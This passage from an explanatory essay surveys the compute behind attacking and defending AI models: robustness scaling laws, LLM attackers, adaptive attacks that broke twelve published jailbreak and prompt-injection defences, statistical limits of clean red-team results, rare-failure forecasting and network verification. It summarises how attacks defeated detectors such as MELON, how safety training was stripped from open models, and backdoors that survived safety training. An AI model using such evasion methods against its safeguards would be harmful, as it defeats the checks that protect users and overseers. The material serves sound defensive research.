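A spam filter has only two possible outputs, and in these experiments it faced the kind of attack it had trained against, in the same place, at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues instead inserted the ten tokens 90% of the way through the input, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, training against suffixes didn't reliably protect models of any size.

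Training against weak attacks doesn't work either. Howe and colleagues trained some classifiers against random tokens, and in Canale's reanalysis, GCG's success rate never fell below 15% for any of them, whatever their size. The exponent of 0.60 therefore applies to one training method against one attack, but an assistant's attackers can choose where to put their text and what kind of attack to use.

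Earlier work on assistants gives no consistent answer. In one study covered by Canale's survey of that work, models of 2.7 to 52 billion weights became harder to red-team as they grew, if they had been trained on human feedback. Another study found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within families of 7 to 70 billion weights. Some attacks get easier as models grow. For example, Hughes and colleagues filled the prompt with examples of harmful answers, and this attack took fewer examples on larger models.

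Canale also ran a pilot on other kinds of bad behaviour, using Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (exponent −0.05). For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever view the user states, the estimated exponent was 0.89, too close to 1 to say whether larger models need a smaller share. Canale also planted a backdoor in models of five sizes. Safety training removed it within 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived at four of the five sizes when the trainer didn't. These tests show how much the exponent depends on the failure being fixed, but none involved an attacker who adapts.

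If the spam result extended to a model with a trillion weights, defence would take 0.003% of pretraining compute. OpenAI used about as much compute on GPT-Red as on a large reinforcement-learning run, which is almost certainly a far larger share of pretraining compute. The two figures cover different attacks, so they don't contradict each other, but the spam result is not a reliable guide to how much compute a developer needs to defend an assistant.

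### A ceiling for images

For image classifiers, the returns on extra compute diminish much sooner. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they added up to 300 million artificial ones. They fitted the loss with the formula

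L = A/N^α + B/M^β + E.

N is the number of weights, M is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms, but E remains no matter how much compute the trainer uses. Better artificial images lower both B and E.

Their best network, which classifies 32 by 32 pixel pictures, reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Pretraining the original seven-billion-weight Llama, a general language model, took about 4 × 10²² by the usual estimate, only about 40 times as many.

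Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors. The estimate extrapolates the formula over a factor of a billion, so the exact figure is unreliable. We can be much more confident that larger runs of the same method won't solve the problem.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited compute. In a small test, people also classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed the rest so much that the original labels no longer fit, so part of the network's remaining error comes from images that don't match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues also matched the previous record with 20% less training compute, and with a network that needs 70% less compute to run, by better balancing network size and the number of training images.

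The image classifiers may differ from the spam filters, which reached attack success rates below 5%, because attackers have more freedom with images. An attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture but only ten tokens in an email. If this explains the difference, assistants that accept long documents and images may resemble the image classifiers more than the spam filters.

### When the attacker is also a language model

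The success of attacks such as PAIR depends on how capable the attacking model is as well as how often it runs. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, using PAIR and three similar attacks with up to 25 tries per request. They measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in many subjects.

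Average success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score. Against any one target, it followed an S-shaped curve:

log(S / (1 − S)) = c + h · g,

where g is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and c and h are constants for that target. With invented values of c = 1 and h = 2, an attacker as capable as the target (g = 0) succeeds 73% of the time. The rate falls to 27% when g is −1 and to 5% when g is −2. In the experiments, success likewise fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

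This benefits defenders who keep moving to more capable models and harms those who leave an old model in service. Attackers don't have to supply the compute that makes their models more capable. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models using about 1,500 harmful examples, a tiny fraction of the training the developers had already done. Each stronger open model therefore puts existing systems at greater risk without requiring much more compute from attackers.

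Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Later Llama models didn't have this advantage, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer than the one it replaces.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They represent a human attacker by a score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a crude substitute for skill at manipulating a model. In their data, an attacker's success was more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than in science and engineering.

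A later attacker, GPT-Red, found far more working attacks than people did, as expected if stronger models make better attackers. But Wallace and colleagues found that it also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries to the target. At least part of that lead probably comes from GPT-Red's training as an attacker, which an exam score doesn't measure.

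## What does it show when a red team with a limited budget finds nothing?

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search proves much less, because a different method, more queries or a more capable attacker might have succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry, since a red team needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. How much a clean result shows therefore depends on what the search could have found.

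### Gradients that lead nowhere

PGD follows the gradient, so it fails if the gradient doesn't point towards an adversarial example. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a program rounds every brightness value in an image to the nearest of 16 levels before the classifier receives it. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves. The classifier looks robust, but a change of 8/255 would still push many values to the next level and might well fool it.

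Athalye and colleagues got around such defences by changing how they computed the gradient. Their program rounds the image in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it computes the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. These gradients are slightly wrong, but they are accurate enough to guide an attack over many steps because the rounded image is close to the original. Against defences that alter the image at random, the program averages the gradient over several random alterations, so each step needs several times as many passes.

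"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. Under the paper's new attacks, six of those fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh fell to 55%. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which doesn't mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

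The new attacks took between 100 and 10,000 steps per image, which is a modest amount of computation for a small classifier. Running the original attacks for longer would have achieved little, because more steps don't help if the gradient is useless. The first evaluations mainly lacked someone who had studied each defence and adapted the attack to it.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search is failing for the wrong reason. One is an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time even when it can change the image without limit. Such an attack could replace the dog with a cat, so any failure comes from a flaw in the attack. Other signs are a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and random guesses that find adversarial examples the gradient search missed. Another is a larger perturbation budget that doesn't help the attacker.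 The collapsed classifiers that Teymourian and colleagues studied showed this last sign, since they resisted changes of 6/255 but failed at 2/255.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search such as GCG. The team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

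The new attack raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%. Against Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of the input, it raised the rate from as low as 1% to above 95%. Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two more defences based on training, failed in every case tested.

Most of the tests on agents used an automated search in which one language model writes the attacks and another judges them, as in PAIR. The judge scores each injection from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied set of the best ones to build on. The search sends the target up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with a fixed attack on up to 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted instructions while working on a task.

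| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
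| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so its failure against the defended versions is no evidence that the defences did anything. A red team can check for this with little computation by first trying its attack on an unprotected copy.

Among successful searches, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Nasr and colleagues found that most searches gained little after 100 to 200 queries. GCG tests 256,000 candidates for one suffix, but the counts aren't directly comparable, because each query in these searches runs an agent on a task, and the search also has to run the two models that write and score the injections.

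The search also succeeded more often when it was given information about the defence. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. With no information about MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. With a full description, it succeeded in 95%, because it learned to write injections that told the agent to ignore the injected text when summarising.

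### What 500 people added

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario. The automated search attempted 29 of them and succeeded in 69% of those. This comparison favours the humans, since many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

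The success rate per submission was often so low that a small test could easily have passed a system that a larger one would break. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with the MELON defence. If every submission had an independent 0.4% chance of success, a red team that stopped after 100 would find nothing 67% of the time, while one that made 1,000 would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

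By these figures, MELON also seems to have made attacks harder, raising the average number of submissions per success from nine to 250. But the rates are noisy. In several other challenges, people succeeded more often against the defended agent than against the undefended one, perhaps because the submissions came from different mixes of experts and beginners.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous conditions. The automated search could read a detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't, and they assumed that attackers have plenty of compute. Their results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much compute an outsider would realistically need. They still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks, though detectors can make a model less useful. With PIGuard installed, Gemini's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74%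 to 39%.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

A clean result is easier to interpret when the test is a random sample of ordinary use. If each request has a probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If none of 3,000 trials produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could therefore still have about 1,000 failures a day. The true number might also be zero, since the test only rules out rates that would probably have produced a failure.

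To lower the bound to one failure a day, the team would need about three million trials without a failure. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that price, if answers average 300 tokens, the answers for 3,000 trials cost $13.50 and those for three million cost $13,500. Reading the prompts and judging the answers would add to this.

The judge also affects the bound. If it misses 47% of failures, as Llama Guard did in Chao and colleagues' test, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.19%, or about 1,900 failures a day. Running more trials with the same judge wouldn't remove the error.

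None of this covers an attacker who learns from each reply, as GPT-Red did when it searched for the four-digit PIN. A tester who made 3,000 independent random guesses would have a 74% chance of missing every time, and would then report an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate. That bound is correct for random guesses, but an attacker who learns from each reply needs only 14 questions to find the PIN.

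Against undefended GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed 80 times. Treating these failures as random trials gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the attack's success rate, but the search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. The bound applies only to the fixed attack on similar scenarios, so it doesn't cover a search that can change the attack.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only successes and failures learns little from 3,000 refusals. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a sample by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. They estimate the probability p that the model's answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, and convert it into a score:

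ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p. The method takes the ten highest scores in the sample and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending this line predicts the scores of rarer queries. If pₙ is the highest probability one expects among n queries, a straight line means that

−log pₙ = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the sample.

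For example, suppose −log pₙ (using natural logarithms) is 12 for 100 queries and 6 for 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of about six in a million and 0.25%. The value halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the line predicts 3 for 10,000 queries and 1.5 for 100,000, or probabilities of 5% and 22%. The worst of the 1,000 tested queries almost always gets a refusal, but the worst of 100,000 queries to a service would be expected to work about a fifth of the time.

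Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for the larger sets. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

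The combined risk over many queries can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk by drawing failure probabilities at random from the sample and the extended line.

The main experiments kept computation low by measuring the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass. Real answers can give the same instructions in many ways, so the researchers also sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, or at least a million answers in all. In 75% of cases in this more realistic test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

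A red team could also use the forecasts to decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues compared two models for writing attack queries, the more capable of which cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often overall. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

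The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false when attackers change their queries after reading the answers. The ten highest scores also have to be far enough into the tail to show its shape. If the sample contains no example of a rare and dangerous kind of query, the line can't predict it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, from hundreds of queries to hundreds of thousands, while a popular service handles billions.

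### What a proof would cost

An agent's design can sometimes rule out an attack. Nasr and colleagues left out of their tests agents such as CaMeL, which fix their list of actions before they read any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection was guaranteed to fail because it arrived too late to add an action. Ruling out attacks this way needs no search and little extra computation, but it doesn't suit tasks where the agent must read something before deciding what to do.

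Proving something about the network itself is much harder. A verification program takes a set of allowed inputs, such as every image within 1/255 of a given photograph, and a property that the output must have, such as the label "dog". It either finds an allowed input whose output lacks that property or proves that none exists.

According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), the basic obstacle is that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, as Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 Reluplex paper. A ReLU is a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one forward pass, but every known method for finding one, or proving that none exists, can take exponentially long in the worst case.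 If 50 ReLUs could each be on or off within the allowed set of inputs, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations.

Practical programs first try a faster calculation that may overestimate the range of possible outputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The next layer adds the two results. Since x₂ cancels out, the sum is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. A program that tracks only the range of each number calculates a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore −4 to 4 for their sum. If the safety limit is 3, the program can't prove that the network is safe, even though it is.

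Methods that track how each number depends on the inputs avoid this error but need more memory. When their estimates are still too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem in two, for example by considering a ReLU's on and off states separately, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that graphics memory is the practical limit.

### How large a network can be

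An annual contest gives a good idea of the networks that researchers try to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of problems. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of its problems let an attacker change one pixel, and others let the attacker change all 150,528 numbers in the image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the same network, but that doesn't mean any program solved all of its problems.

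The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on more than its number of weights. One network in the 2025 contest had up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, so a program could divide its input space into small regions. The contest's vision transformers, which use the same kind of layers as language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers had cut them to two or three layers because transformers are difficult to verify. Llama-2-7B-Chat has about 50 times as many weights as VGGNet16 and about 90,000 times as many as these transformers.

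Each proof covers only one set of inputs, usually the area around a single image. The transformer problems had a limit of 100 seconds each. At that limit, checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take up to 11.6 days on one machine, and some checks would probably end without an answer. The proofs also would not cover new photographs that users upload.

In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed guaranteed limits on the output of a much larger but very simple network, with a single hidden layer. They split a layer with about a billion weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory from 26.8 gigabytes on one processor to 13.5 on each of two. They did not run a complete verification on this network, but they did obtain a complete proof for a CIFAR-100 classifier from a family that had between 2.5 and 3.8 million weights in the 2025 contest.

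Even a completed proof relies on correct software. The contest awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Verification usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round each result, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels can count as a counterexample on one machine and not on another. Ladner and colleagues changed the contest's rules in 2026 because of this problem.

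For a language model, the greater difficulty is specifying what to prove. With an image classifier, researchers can precisely define the allowed inputs, for example as every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 1/255. Nobody has defined a comparable set of all the ways a person might ask for help with a weapon, or a formula for when an answer would be harmful.

### A guarantee by majority vote

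Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, avoids analysing the network's internal calculations. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each noisy copy gets the winning label with a probability of at least p, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution. The formula applies when p is above one half.

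The program estimates a safe lower limit for p by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the required confidence is 99.9%. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.9931 and R is about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 and R is about 0.95. A hundred times as much computation therefore increases the guaranteed distance by about half.

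Even the larger distance doesn't cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget, because changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a total change of 1.74. At 100,000 passes per image, certification takes about 67 times as much computation as Lin's PGD test with 50 steps and ten restarts. However, the guarantee holds against every attack within the certified distance, including ones nobody has invented yet. The method works on a network of any size that can still recognise noisy images, but every new image needs its own set of passes.

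### The budgets that testers disclose

Without a proof, readers have to judge a clean result by the effort behind it. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting that effort. Only three of the six exercises they studied published examples of the harmful behaviour found, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Access also varied, from crowdworkers who could use a model only through its ordinary interface to some experts who received versions without safety guardrails.

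Developers have disclosed more since then, but in units that are hard to compare. Anthropic reported hours of human work. Testers spent 4,720 hours attacking its prototype classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. That result was informative about the prototype but didn't carry over to the later version, which the public broke within about 3,700 hours.

OpenAI reported the training compute for GPT-Red relative to its own large runs. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and they don't treat GPT-5.6's lower failure rates as proof of security. Nasr and colleagues reported queries, attempts and prize money. They ran the search with its limit of 800 queries and also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. They conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove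 that the defense is broken".

One of Feffer and colleagues' questions for testers is whether their resources match those of a real adversary. Finding nothing in 100 queries through a public interface may be reassuring about a casual user with one account, but it is weak evidence that the defence would hold against a group that can make thousands of attempts, study a published description of the defence and practise on an open model.
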